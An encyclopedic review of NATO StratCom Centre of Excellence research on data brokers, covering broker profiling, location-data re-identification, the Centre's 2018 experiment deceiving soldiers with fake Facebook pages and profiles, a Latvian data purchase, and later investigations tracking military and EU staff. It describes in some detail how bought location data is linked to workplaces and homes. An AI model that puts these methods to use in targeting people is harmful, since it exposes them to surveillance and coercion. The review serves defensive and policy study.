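# NATO StratCom Centre of Excellence research on data brokers and commercially available personal data

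## The Centre and the trade in personal data

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE, or "the Centre") is a research and training body in Riga, Latvia. It studies how the alliance and its members communicate, and how others try to influence their soldiers and citizens. Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom founded it in 2014, and it gained NATO accreditation on 1 September that year. NATO (2024) defines a centre of excellence as a body that one or more nations sponsor for its expertise in a particular subject, outside the NATO Command Structure. The Centre states that it does not speak for NATO and that its member nations staff and finance it. Data brokers, the companies that collect personal data from many sources, combine it and sell it, are relevant to the Centre's work because the data that helps a shop choose its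 advertising audience can also help a hostile state choose whom to influence. Biteniece, in *Third-Party Services and Fake News Media Sites*, a chapter that the Centre published, discusses this use of advertising technology for "targeted information activities". During a 2018 exercise, the Centre's researchers had collected data on soldiers and used it to influence them, but this left open how much data an adversary could buy.

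*Data Brokers and Security*, by Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats, took up that question. The 40-page report describes the industry, sets out the risks to armed forces and recounts an attempt to buy data on people in Latvia. Its publication date is uncertain. Its file name gives January 2020, but its notes cite web pages read in October 2020, and NATO StratCom COE still called it "upcoming" at a webinar on 4 November 2020. Mannix (2022), in *Personal Data Exploitation and Social Media Manipulation as a Security Threat*, cites it as 2021. Most of the report's account of the industry is second-hand, drawn mainly from a 2014 inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, and from work by campaign groups and journalists.

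### What counts as a broker, and how big the business is

Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats use the Federal Trade Commission's definition of data brokers as companies whose main business is to gather personal information about consumers from various sources, analyse it, and share it or what they derive from it. Typical purposes are marketing, checking identities and detecting fraud. Acxiom, Experian and Oracle are among the large brokers. Reviglio (2022), in *The untamed and discreet role of data brokers in surveillance capitalism*, finds no authoritative definition in American or European law, and cites Google and Facebook as hard to classify because they hold vast amounts of personal data but get most of it from their own users. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), newer American laws define a broker as a business that sells data it did not collect directly from the consumer, or data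 on consumers with whom it has no direct relationship.

The industry has no agreed definition, so estimates of its size are imprecise. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats give its revenue as $178 billion on one page, a figure from a 2019 magazine article, and about $200 billion on another, without reconciling the two. They cite the consultancy Gartner for a count of 5,000 brokers worldwide, and repeat a forecast that the whole data economy would be worth $400 billion by 2025. Reviglio takes a figure of more than $200 billion from a newspaper column, but warns that the industry's secrecy makes any total hard to estimate. Wetzling and Dietrich (2022), in *Disproportionate use of commercially and publicly available data*, quote a market-research firm's value of $240.3 billion for 2021, alongside a count of just over 4,000 companies. There is no sound current figure. The Centre for Information Policy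 Leadership's *Understanding Data Brokers* (2026) still describes brokers as poorly understood by policymakers.

The Centre's report gives a misleading figure for the illegal market in data. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats put this market at $1.5 trillion and the legal one at $200 billion, but as they explain on the preceding page, the $1.5 trillion is an estimate by the security company Bromium of the revenue from all cybercrime. They say stolen data makes up "a sizable proportion" of that revenue but not how much. It would have to make up about 13% to equal the legal trade. It may well do so, but the report has no evidence of this, and its suggestion that the black market could be the more profitable of the two is a guess.

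### How brokers build a profile

A broker usually has no dealings with the people in its files. Much of its data comes from public records such as property registers, court filings, professional licences, voter rolls, and marriage and divorce records. Shops, lenders and publishers supply commercial records such as purchases, loyalty cards, warranty registrations and subscriptions. Online tracking adds browsing histories, social media profiles and data from phones. Some of this tracking uses cookies, small files that let a company recognise a browser across websites. On phones, much of it uses software development kits, packages of ready-made code that, as Reviglio explains, brokers usually give to app developers free of charge. The kits save developers work and send the broker data from the phones that run the app.

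*Out of control*, a 2020 study by Christl, Edwards and colleagues for the Norwegian Consumer Council, recorded the traffic from ten popular phone apps, including dating apps and period trackers. The apps sent user data to at least 135 other companies, according to *NCC Report* (2020), a summary by the European digital rights group EDRi. Brokers specialise and trade data with one another to fill gaps, so a record may pass through several companies before it reaches its final buyer.

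These records use different identifiers. A property register has a name and a street address, a loyalty card may have an email address, and an app has only a code for the phone. To combine two records, a broker needs a detail that appears in both. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats use an example from Christl and colleagues to show how this can work without a name.

Suppose a broker receives data from an app on someone's phone. The data includes the phone's advertising identifier, a code that the operating system gives to apps so that advertisers can recognise the device, and its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection at that moment. When the owner opens the app at home, the IP address is that of the home Wi-Fi network, and the broker can use it to work out where the owner lives. A computer on the same network has the same IP address, so the broker can add the computer to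 the phone's profile and recognise the owner whenever a device at that address requests a page within its advertising network. The broker can then follow the owner across both devices and use activity on one to choose advertisements for the other.

The IP address is the least reliable part of this method, because everyone in a household uses the same one. A profile made this way could easily mix one person's habits with those of a spouse, a child or a guest. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats present the example as how profiling "could work" and do not say how often such a match is right.

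### What brokers infer and sell

Brokers hold two types of data. Observed data records facts about a person, such as a purchase, a date of birth or a visit to a web page. Inferred data consists of guesses that the broker models from observed data. In the report's example, someone's visits to web pages about bungee jumping are observed data, from which a broker may infer an interest in the sport, and from that a taste for risk. One observation can support many guesses, which helps to explain the size of the profiles that brokers advertise. Acxiom claimed in 2018 to offer more than 10,000 attributes on 2.5 billion consumers.

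Brokers make several products from this material. The simplest is a list of people who share an observed feature. A segment is a group defined by both observed and inferred data, such as people who probably like dangerous sports. A look-alike model predicts what a person will do from the past behaviour of similar people. A score expresses the likelihood of some behaviour as a number, and the best known is the credit score. The effect on the people described depends on who buys the product. A travel agency might buy the dangerous-sports segment to advertise holidays, while an insurer might use it to raise premiums.

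Even a plain mailing list can contain personal details that its user does not expect. In 2014 the American office supplies retailer OfficeMax sent a man a promotional letter with the words "Daughter killed in car crash" in the address. His daughter had died more than a year before. The company blamed a list it had rented through another firm. The man was left wondering who had recorded the death and why the retailer would have any use for that information.

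Some brokers sell ready-made marketing lists online and email them within minutes. Expensive services work to order, often screen the buyer and set conditions in a contract. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats found starting prices of £2,500 at Tamoco, a British reseller of location data, and $20,000 at Onemata, an American one. The final price depended on the months of history, the region and the attributes the buyer wanted, and probably most of all on exclusivity. An expert they consulted had paid $200,000 for historical data on the locations of improvised bombs in conflict zones. Screening is not standard across the industry, and a contract gives the broker little control over data it has already delivered. A representative of one company, Oxydata, admitted to *Wired* that it could not make all its clients follow good data protection practice.

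The data for sale also varies by country. The Centre's researchers used Datarade, a search service for data products, to compare the United States, France, India, Latvia and Kenya. Some form of location data was on offer for all five. Psychographic data, which describes personality and attitudes, was available only for the United States and France, and data on patients and court cases only for the United States. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats attribute this partly to weak American privacy law. According to Reviglio's summary, European law covers all processing of personal data by private companies and generally requires a person's explicit consent for sensitive categories.

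### From a record to a name

Brokers often answer complaints about privacy by saying that their records are anonymous. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats reply that it is easy to re-identify the people in such records by combining them with other data. They cite a study in which location points were enough "under the right conditions" to identify 95% of the people in a data set, but do not specify the conditions.

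de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of location data on one and a half million people. The data gave each person's position hour by hour, and only as precisely as the phone company's antennas allowed. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. In other words, for nearly everyone, no other person in the data had been in the same four places at the same four times. Blurring the data helped surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution, so if the data became ten times coarser, it would keep about 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 79%, of its uniqueness. Nor does a bigger crowd offer much cover. A 2021 follow-up, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, extrapolates from data on one million people to a population of 20 million.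 It arrives at a lower bound of 73% unique with four points and 90% with five.

To name the person behind a unique trace, someone must already know a few places and times for that person, perhaps from dated photographs or from a home and work address. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, a 2015 review, reports that where home and work addresses were known, Zang and colleagues could identify up to 35% of a network's users from the two phone towers that each used most. The figure for broker data could be higher or lower. GPS coordinates from an app can pick out a building, which a phone tower cannot, but many apps report a position only occasionally, and the 95% result rests on hourly data. The 2013 study therefore shows that removing names is poor protection, but not that a buyer could name 95% of the people in a data set bought from a broker.

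### How much of the data is right

Even when a record is matched to the right person, its contents can be wrong. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats say their research indicates that on average "only 50–60% of data can be considered precise". They do not say how they measured this, which brokers they checked or what they mean by precise, so the figure is best read as an informed impression. Other evidence also suggests that much broker data is inaccurate. The journalist Caitlyn Renee Miller wrote in *The Atlantic* that she paid $50 for a report on herself and found about half of it inaccurate, though this is only one case. Reviglio cites a stronger test by Venkatadri and colleagues, who examined broker data through Facebook's advertising system in 2019 and found at least 40% of the attributes "not at all accurate", including some about people's finances. The Federal Trade Commission had found that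 brokers did not typically check the quality of what they took from public sources, which is one likely cause of the errors.

A list is less reliable when a buyer needs several facts to be right at once. Suppose a buyer wants people of a certain age who work for a certain employer and are in debt. If each attribute is right 50% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right for 12.5% of the people on the list (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). At 60%, the share is 21.6%. On a list of 1,000 names, between 125 and 216 people would fit the full description. Real errors are probably not independent, because a broker that has merged two people's records is likely to get several attributes wrong together. When errors cluster this way, more records are right on all three attributes than these figures suggest.

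Unreliable data hardly matters to advertisers, whose campaigns can pay for themselves even if they reach many of the wrong people. For an adversary, a list this unreliable is a poor way to find one particular officer. But an adversary who needs only a few indebted soldiers, and does not mind which, could start with the same 1,000 names and check them against social media.

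## Two experiments: deceiving soldiers and buying data in Latvia

In 2018, the Centre ran an experiment on soldiers during an exercise in an allied country. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) describes the experiment's method and results. The Centre then bought data in Latvia in 2020.

### How the exercise experiment worked

The researchers joined the exercise's red team, the group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses. They wanted to know how much data they could collect, which methods worked, and whether they could get soldiers to leave their positions or neglect their duties. They spent three to four weeks planning the operation, setting up false accounts, studying the information already online and writing their messages. Bay and Biteniece call this a limited effort compared with that of the Internet Research Agency,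 the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 American election. They say an operation of that size needs months of preparation.

The team used Facebook advertisements to draw soldiers to honeypot pages, which are designed to attract a particular group. Some pages republished news about the exercise, and others imitated the official page of the armed forces. The pages promoted closed groups. The security researcher Schneier (2019) explains in *Attacking Soldiers on Social Media* that the team used false profiles in these groups to ask soldiers about their battalions and their work. Four of the five profiles impersonated real members of the armed forces, and the fifth belonged to an invented person.

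The researchers got soldiers' names from the membership of the groups. They looked these people up in open databases and on people search engines, which compile information about individuals. They also followed the soldiers' accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and sent them messages. Once the researchers had sent a soldier a friend request, Facebook began to suggest similar people as friends, even if the soldier never accepted. Bay and Biteniece say that this made it "extremely easy" to map whole units and battalions from a single member. Before the experiment, they had also found that one of Facebook's search features listed people as employees of an organisation even when those people had hidden their workplace. They reported the fault to Facebook.

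The team kept no personal data after the experiment. Bay, Bertolin and colleagues (2019) add in *Responding to Cognitive Security Challenges*, which contains the study, that the team controlled access and regularly deleted anything that automated processes such as web caches had picked up. These precautions were sensible, but they probably also mean that nobody can now check the results against the original material.

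### What the team learned, and what Facebook stopped

The researchers identified every member of certain units and found the locations of several battalions. They learned about troop movements to and from the exercise, and the dates of its active phases. They located individual participants, including soldiers from units essential to the mission, to within about one kilometre. Instagram provided the most timely information because soldiers used it during the exercise, while Twitter provided nothing useful.

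The researchers learned more by manipulating soldiers into talking than by looking at their accounts. Bay and Biteniece write that they obtained phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment from all of the soldiers they manipulated. That success rate is remarkable for any deception, so either the number of soldiers was small or the researchers counted only those who answered them.

Facebook removed some of the false pages and profiles, and the time this took varied widely:

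| What the team created | How long it lasted | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot pages | Two weeks | A report to Facebook |
| Pages imitating an existing page | One to two hours | Breach of Facebook's terms |
| Four profiles impersonating real people | Two lasted two hours, one lasted a day and one survived | Reports to Facebook, or activity that Facebook found suspicious |
| One invented profile | Survived | None |
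| Closed groups | Survived | None |

Five profiles are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but it makes sense that the invented soldier outlasted most of the copies, since a real soldier or a colleague can notice an impostor and complain. The armed forces reported several of the false profiles and pages, and someone once circulated a warning about a fake page. When Facebook shut down the honeypot pages, the team lost the audience it had gained through advertising and could no longer target advertisements at the pages' followers. But the closed groups stayed up, so the team could keep talking to the soldiers who had already joined.

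### How many soldiers did it influence?

Bay and Biteniece say that the personal information they found "enabled us to instil undesirable behaviour during the exercise". They do not say what the behaviour was, how many soldiers they targeted or how many complied. For reasons of operational security, they also withhold their exact methods and how successful these were. Copp (2019) also noted in *Military Times* that they did not specify the behaviour.

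In February 2019 Business Insider, citing *Wired*, reported that the researchers had identified 150 soldiers and persuaded some to leave their posts, all for $60. Neither figure is in the 2019 study, but the Centre published similar ones a year later. *Camouflage for the Digital Domain* (Bay, Batrla and Twetman, 2020) reports that the researchers identified more than 150 soldiers and had an advertising budget of about $60. It also confirms that individual soldiers left their positions against orders. The $60 was the cost of targeted advertising on Facebook, as ThePrint's *A NATO study successfully tricked soldiers into sharing sensitive data* correctly states. Business Insider's wording suggests that it covered the whole operation, but a month's wages for even a small team would come to far more.

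Other accounts are hard to reconcile. According to The Economist's *Preparing for conflicts by cyber-means* (2019), the exercise was Latvia's national one of August 2018, which mobilised more than 10,000 people. The article reports that the researchers could identify about 10% of them and made one soldier leave his post. Ten per cent would be about 1,000 people, several times the Centre's "more than 150". Perhaps the larger figure is an estimate of how many the team could have identified, but none of the accounts explains the gap. VOA's *Russian State Media Mocks NATO for 'Catfishing' Troops* also places the experiment in Latvia, but describes the exercise as multinational and reports that at least two soldiers left their posts to meet a fictitious woman from the dating app Tinder. The Centre's two accounts don't mention Latvia or Tinder, although Bay and Biteniece do call the exercise a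 national one. Privacy International's *Tracking soldiers* states that the researchers used blackmail to make soldiers follow their orders, which the Centre does not report.

No one can calculate a success rate without knowing how many soldiers the team targeted. Two soldiers out of five would be an alarming result, and two out of 500 would be a much weaker one, though even one absent soldier can matter if he holds an important position. The experiment also had no comparison group. To test whether personal data made the messages more persuasive, the team would have had to send some soldiers messages based on their data and others a general message, then compare the responses. If VOA's account is right, the bait may have needed little personal data, because an attractive dating profile can appeal to many people.

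The experiment showed that a few people with less than a month to prepare could identify soldiers, follow an exercise and get at least one person to disobey an order. Jānis Sārts, the Centre's director, went further, telling *Wired* that "everybody has a button" and that openly available information is enough to find it. This is plausible for some people. Nora Biteniece, one of the researchers, gave the example of a married serviceman who used dating apps, which an adversary could exploit. But the experiment does not support a claim about everybody, and some of its most useful information came from deceiving soldiers rather than from open sources. In the same volume, Bay and colleagues recommend making such experiments a regular part of tactical exercises. If the armed forces did so and kept anonymous counts, they could supply the missing rates.

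### Shopping for data on Latvians

Most earlier tests of what brokers sell took place in the United States and used types of data that may be much harder to get elsewhere. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats therefore studied Latvia, a small European country, to learn what data was for sale, how easy it was to buy, what it cost and how the seller would deliver it.

A search on Datarade showed 82 categories of data on Latvia from about 300 companies, including physical addresses, IP addresses, property and pharmaceutical data. Many of these categories, however, held only one data set or a few very small ones, partly because few phones in Latvia used the apps from which the data came. The researchers considered limiting their search to one neighbourhood of Riga, but a smaller area would have left them with even fewer phones, and they learned from their contact with brokers that users were scattered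 and data was scarce.

The researchers then approached three brokers that served the Latvian market. They struggled to find data sets with enough points to track people, identify them or map their behaviour, and the few suitable sets cost too much for the experiment. A British company quoted the lowest base price, just under £3,000, and an American company's was more than six times as high. The volumes of Latvian data were too low for the brokers to calculate a final price accurately.

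The sellers were also reluctant to hand over raw data, meaning the individual records, and preferred to sell it in processed form. They asked how the buyer would use, store and process the data. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats praise this diligence, although elsewhere they say the industry screens its customers only sporadically. Both statements can be true, because three brokers are a tiny sample of the industry. The brokers' questions might not stop a hostile buyer, because an intelligence service could set up a company with a believable marketing purpose and prepare its answers. The researchers do not report trying this, so their experience does not show how easily a false answer would satisfy a broker.

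The researchers concluded that brokers pose a smaller security risk in a country where data is scarce than in the United States. Scarcity depends on more than population. Kenya has more internet users than Latvia but fewer categories of data for sale, which the researchers attributed to other features of a market, such as its laws and how much local businesses rely on data.

### A marketing analysis of Riga

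For the data broker report, the researchers paid a four-figure sum to a marketing research company in Eastern Europe for an analysis of a group of people in Riga, based on mobile phone data from the summer of 2020. Such companies act as intermediaries between brokers and customers. The researchers bought no raw data, according to the chapter on the experiment, although the introduction says they "purchased consumer data from an analytics company".

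To select the group, the company combined advertising identifiers with GPS coordinates. A phone qualified if it appeared inside the target area on at least three different days. This rule would exclude most people who were only passing through and keep those who lived, worked or regularly spent time there. The resulting audience was slightly more than 100,000 people, though the true number could be somewhat lower because some people carry two phones. If the price was in euros or dollars, the analysis cost between one and ten cents per person, based on an audience of 100,000.

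An audience of this size is compatible with the brokers' lack of data because three sightings over a summer are enough to count a phone as part of an audience. A buyer would need many more sightings to follow the phone's owner from home to work and back.

The analysis described the group's age, gender and civil status, and its habits in shopping, travel, sport and mobile banking. It listed the shops, bars and coffee shops the group favoured, and the apps and websites it used most. It also showed the areas where members spent their days and nights, which suggested where they worked and lived. The company compared the group with a reference population and recommended channels for reaching the group, as it would for any advertiser.

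### What an adversary could do with it

The researchers then listed ways an adversary could exploit the product. The adversary could combine demographic details with location data to identify people. It could track people between home and work to find out who worked at a military facility. It could watch the places the group preferred. It could also use the group's favourite apps and websites to plan an influence campaign, for example by placing misleading material where these people went for news.

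The first two uses need records of individuals. An adversary might learn from an analysis that 40% of a group uses a certain messaging app and that many of its members spend the night in a certain district, but not whether a particular officer does either. Re-identification works on records that each describe one person, and the researchers do not report receiving any. A person can also be identified from a summary if it divides people into very small groups, such as the only woman over 60 in a particular building, but Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats do not indicate that the Riga analysis was this detailed.

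The other two uses are more realistic. An adversary does not need names to watch a popular bar or place stories on a popular website, so the Riga analysis could help a propagandist much as it would help a shop. The method would probably be of more military interest if the target area were a barracks. The same rule of three appearances on different days would then select many of the people who worked there, and even a summary of their habits could help an adversary. The researchers did not try this. They defined an audience in Riga but did not identify or influence anyone in it.

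Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats overstate their result when they write that their analysis "confirmed some of the risks" described earlier in the report, since a list of possible uses cannot confirm that any of them works. They argue more convincingly that raw data, though hard to obtain, "is available to persistent buyers". The brokers did have a few suitable data sets, which the team turned down because of the price, and a state could afford far more than a research project. Norwegian journalists had also recently bought raw location data from a British broker. But the Centre's team never examined the expensive Latvian sets, so it could not say whether they would have been good enough to follow a soldier.

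The report's conclusion opens by calling brokers a weak link in national security, a phrase taken from a magazine article, and says that the study confirms this. It then says, more carefully, that the risk varies with the data available in a country and with the adversary's abilities and resources, and that cost and difficulty limit the potential for harm in Latvia. The experiment supports this second position better. Latvia's thin market offers some protection against an adversary with little money, but it may offer very little against a well-funded intelligence service, a case the experiment did not test.

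### Between the purchase and the soldier

An adversary relying on purchased data would have to buy the records, identify the soldiers in them, find something that might influence each one, send a message and get a response. The exercise experiment covered the later steps, using data that the team had found online or obtained by deception. The Latvian purchase covered only part of the first step, buying the records. No one at the Centre traced a purchased record to a soldier and used it to change the soldier's behaviour.

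The two experiments overlap a little. Bay and Biteniece count people search engines such as Spokeo and Pipl among data brokers, and they used such search engines in the exercise, but they do not say how much these contributed. They also bought advertising on Facebook, which held the data on its users and showed them the advertisements, so the researchers could reach soldiers without first having a file on them. Bay and Biteniece explain that, at the time, an advertiser could also upload a list of contacts from elsewhere and have Facebook show advertisements to the people on it. An adversary could have used this to advertise to soldiers on a broker's list without re-identifying anyone. The Centre describes the method but did not test it with purchased data.

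Bought data would also have been a poor substitute for some of what the team obtained in 2018. Soldiers on Instagram revealed their locations during the exercise, whereas historical data would show only where they had been. The researchers could also ask a soldier to fill a gap or clear up a doubt, while a buyer has to work with the broker's errors or check the records by other means.

Buying data has the advantage that the target is unlikely to notice. In the exercise, the armed forces reported false pages and profiles, and Facebook removed several within hours. Soldiers in a broker's files would have had nothing to report, because no one had contacted them. At that stage the broker is best placed to notice a suspicious buyer, so its questions about how the data will be used are an important safeguard. The Latvian purchase tested this safeguard only with buyers who meant no harm.

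## What commercial data exposes about military and government staff

The Centre bought no individual records in Latvia, so its account of what such records reveal about soldiers rests mostly on other people's investigations. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats organise the account around five types of military asset, a list they took from a Swedish Armed Forces handbook:

| Asset | Data that exposes it | What an adversary could do |
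|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Personal details, preferences, social media data, location | Blackmail, manipulate, impersonate or watch people |
| Equipment | Device identifiers, records of device use, card details | Map communications, learn about equipment, steal from cards |
| Information | Details of staff and of how they use computer systems | Trick staff into giving access, expose staff lists |
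| Facilities | Location, personal and user data | Find secret sites, identify who works there, enter under a false identity |
| Activities | Location data, personal details, preferences | Track troop movements, find exercises and disrupt them |

The data broker report warns that its categories overlap and that its list is incomplete. It gives examples for every category except information, but most have little to do with brokers, and someone bought the data in only one of them. Investigators at Bellingcat tracked soldiers through the beer-rating app Untappd, journalists found bases from exercise routes on the fitness app Strava, and Japanese researchers recreated fingerprints from photographs. The New York Times obtained a file of some 50 billion location points and identified members of the US president's Secret Service detail. The report covers civilian staff only through cases like this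 one.

### From a base to a home address

In 2020 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK paid a British broker NOK 35,000, about $3,800, for supposedly anonymous location data on 140,000 phones. As Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats recount, the journalists picked out the phones that were regularly at military bases, followed them after working hours, and saw where the bases' staff lived. An adversary with a home address can often find the resident's name in a public register or on a letterbox. After NRK published its story, the British and Norwegian data protection authorities began reviewing the broker.

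The price comes to a quarter of a krone per phone, or less than three US cents. But the 140,000 phones were equivalent to only 2.6% of Norway's population of about 5.4 million. If soldiers were as likely as anyone else to be in the data, a base with 1,000 staff would yield about 26 phones, which would be enough for an adversary who does not mind which soldier to approach.

*Camouflage for the Digital Domain* (Bay et al.) describes how the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter had done much the same a year earlier. It bought location data from brokers and tracked people who worked at or visited the Security Police, the armed forces and the signals intelligence agency. It too linked workplaces to homes by comparing where phones were by day and by night. Its reporters then interviewed some of the people they had identified, which confirmed that at least some of the identifications were right. Those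 interviewed had not known that apps were collecting and selling their data.

The Centre made one check of its own, on a fitness app's website. Bay and colleagues looked at twenty running and cycling routes on a single military base and counted more than 12,300 recorded runs and 3,500 rides. Most users had put their full name and address on the app's leader boards, often with a photograph. Some tracks led off the base and were probably patrols. The latest activity was only a week old, although the armed forces already had rules on social media. The totals are for runs and rides rather than people, and some users may have given a false name or position.

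Nobody had to buy this data, so the check is evidence about soldiers' habits, not about brokers. Those habits have persisted. According to Marino, in *Commercial location data and military exposure*, a French naval officer recorded a run on the deck of the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle in March 2026, and Strava revealed the ship's position in the Mediterranean.

### Lists of soldiers at 12 cents a name

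Linking location data to a name takes some investigation, but brokers also sell data with names included. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) tested how easily an outsider could buy such data in the United States. The researchers, based at Duke University and funded by the US Military Academy, searched the websites of 533 brokers for words such as "military". They contacted twelve brokers and bought eight data sets from three of them. They used an American web domain for five purchases, and a .asia domain and an internet address in Singapore for the other three, to see whether brokers would treat a foreign buyer differently.

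The researchers bought nearly 50,000 records for about $10,300, at prices from $0.12 to $0.32 each. Every record had a name, a home address and an email address. Some datasets also included net worth, credit rating, religion, health conditions, the ages of children or an interest in casinos. The researchers could also request data on people near particular bases, including Fort Bragg and Quantico, and did so using a .asia domain.

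Some brokers hardly checked who was buying. One wanted to verify the team's identity if it paid by credit card, but not if it paid by bank transfer. The same broker later complained that it could not vet the .asia company, then sold the company everything it had requested except financial data. Others were stricter. Two refused to deal with a buyer that had no website and was not a verified company, and one would not supply location data around military sites.

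In The Record's *Data brokers are selling US service members’ secrets, researchers find*, Sherman calls the study "kind of the floor" of what a foreign actor could do, since Russian agencies are free to lie. That is probably right, but the team's honesty may also have helped it buy the data. The team gave Duke's address for its payments, so an attentive broker could have seen that the Singaporean buyer was connected to an American university.

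The study does not establish how many people on these lists actually serve. In a set of 4,951 supposedly active-duty personnel around Washington, 51% were women and 72% were Republicans, compared with about 17% and 34% in the forces as a whole, according to Sherman and colleagues. If women made up the usual 17% of the genuine service members on the list, at most about 59% of the list could be genuine (0.49 ÷ 0.83), and only if everyone listed by mistake was a woman. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the broker may instead have drawn on an unrepresentative part of the forces. They did not check the records against real people. According to the Army Cyber Institute's *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, which builds on the Duke study, neither the Army nor the Defense Department has confirmed the accuracy of what brokers sell.

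### Germany and Brussels

European journalists have since obtained far more location data than NRK did. According to *Databroker Files* (Meineck 2024), the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk have been investigating the trade since February 2024 and have obtained 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people. The journalists reportedly used the data to build movement profiles of tens of thousands of security and military personnel, with details such as names, family circumstances and hobbies. This claim comes from a US Justice Department memorandum cited in *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface. The account is third-hand, and it seems unlikely that a team of reporters identified so many people by name. More probably, they found tens of thousands of phones at sensitive sites and named some of the owners.

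Sherman's commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, describes how journalists could see hundreds of thousands of signals from thousands of devices at three sites in Germany: the Grafenwöhr training area, Ramstein Air Base and Büchel, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. The journalists could follow phones to the schools that soldiers' children attended. They also saw four phones travel from Ramstein to a brothel, which is information that could be used for blackmail. A Lithuanian company had sold the data to an American broker.

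The most recent cases involve civilian officials. A group of European media received free samples from brokers, and NL Times reports that the Belgian data contained 278 million coordinates from 2.6 million phones, collected over several weeks of 2024 and 2025. The journalists found 756 phones in the European Parliament and 264 at the European Commission's headquarters, and identified some of the owners from their movements. NL Times also gives 453 phones for NATO headquarters, while other reports give 543, so one of the figures probably has two digits swapped. Some of these phones must belong to visitors, lobbyists or reporters, so the totals are not counts of officials. Nicolas Baudoux of the Belgian newspaper L'Echo said two weeks of data were enough to identify people, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at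 risk* (2026).

Governments now say that adversaries use such data too. According to CSIS, US Central Command has acknowledged reports that an adversary in the Middle East used commercially available location data to watch or target American personnel. The statement, as CSIS quotes it, does not name the adversary or mention any deaths, so the headline of Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data To Target And Kill* (2026) goes further than the statement does. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has warned defence companies that Russia could use such data against their staff in the same way. In May 2026 members of the US Congress asked the Pentagon how the data trade endangers soldiers. *Die Woche, als die Databroker Files weiter Kreise zogen* (Meineck, 2026) traces their question to the findings in Germany.

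### Is a small country still safer?

Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats concluded from the Latvian purchase that brokers are less dangerous where data is scarce. The later purchases do not overturn this, because none of them tested Latvia or a country as small. The Centre would have expected the American results, since the United States is a large market, as is Germany. Belgium has about six times as many people as Latvia. Norway fits the conclusion least well, because it has fewer than three times as many people as Latvia, yet NRK could track people to their homes with the data it bought. NRK paid roughly what a British company quoted to the Centre as a starting price for Latvian data.

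The supply also seems to have grown. The 2.6 million phones in the Belgian samples are equivalent to about 22% of the country's population, against 2.6% in NRK's data. The comparison is rough because the Belgian total combines several weeks of data and includes travellers. Many of the phones may also have only a handful of location points, although the average is 107. But the samples were free, whereas the Centre found the few suitable Latvian datasets too expensive. The Centre's prices and counts date from 2020, and Latvia should not rely on them now.

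A small data market in Latvia does not protect Latvian staff who work abroad. A Latvian officer who carries a phone around Brussels while posted to NATO headquarters is as exposed to the data market there as anyone else. Soldiers from larger countries who serve in Latvia also bring phones with apps from home, which can keep collecting their data.

### What the Centre recommended

Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats find four weaknesses in the data broker industry. Brokers collect too much data and use it without restraint. They store it insecurely and often indefinitely. Nobody oversees what their customers do with it, and outsiders can hardly see how companies collect, process and sell it. They argue that any remedy has to address all four weaknesses.

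They also make five recommendations to NATO and other military organisations:

- Treat awareness as a first step, useful only if it changes behaviour.
- Protect data as critical infrastructure.
- Control the data that the organisation and its personnel generate.
- Use red teams to find out what an adversary could learn.
- Exploit the potential of data for military purposes.

*Camouflage for the Digital Domain* had already set out a longer programme under the headings assess, prevent and defend. Commanders would assess the danger by asking which cameras and sensors in an area an enemy could use, and what soldiers or their families might give away. Prevention would include training, rules on devices, and practical help such as secure routers for soldiers' homes. To defend themselves, forces would monitor the internet for hostile activity, work with social media companies, disrupt an adversary's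 data collection and test their own units.

Bay and colleagues argue that taking soldiers' phones away is not enough. By the time a conflict starts, companies may already have recorded the soldiers' routines, and a soldier without a phone cannot notice an impostor online. The NRK purchase supports the point about routines, since a home address remains useful after the phone is taken away.

The Centre based the programme on its exercise experiment, expert workshops and a literature review, but did not test whether the measures reduce what an adversary can buy. Training looks like the weakest measure, because even a careful soldier has little control over what a bank, a shop or a relative's phone passes on. The Army Cyber Institute advises the US Army not to rely on training. Instead, it proposes a service to remove soldiers and their families from brokers' files, a block on commercial trackers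 on Army devices, and a permanent red team to examine what outsiders can find or buy.

### What governments have done

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has forbidden American companies to sell sensitive personal data in bulk to buyers in six countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or to companies that those buyers control. If a seller markets the data as about government or military staff, the ban applies to any quantity. Contracts with other foreign buyers must forbid resale to the six countries.

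The rule would probably not have stopped Duke's .asia purchases, because Singapore is not on the list. A hostile service could set up a company there and sign the contract. It also binds only American sellers, so a European company could still sell data on American soldiers in Germany. CSIS still suggests the programme as a possible starting point for a common policy among allies.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader, since it applies whoever the buyer is. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, for each purpose, and accepting advertising in a weather app is hardly consent to the sale of one's movements. Meineck describes the trade in phone location data as mostly illegal. Yet brokers were still giving away samples seven years after the law took effect. heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market* dates the newest to July 2025. CSIS also considers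 the GDPR insufficient against this threat. The problem seems to be enforcement, which is hard when data passes through several companies and the last one is outside the EU. The Commission responded to the Brussels findings by tightening its guidelines for staff, which leaves them to do much of the work of protecting their own location data.

### Governments as customers

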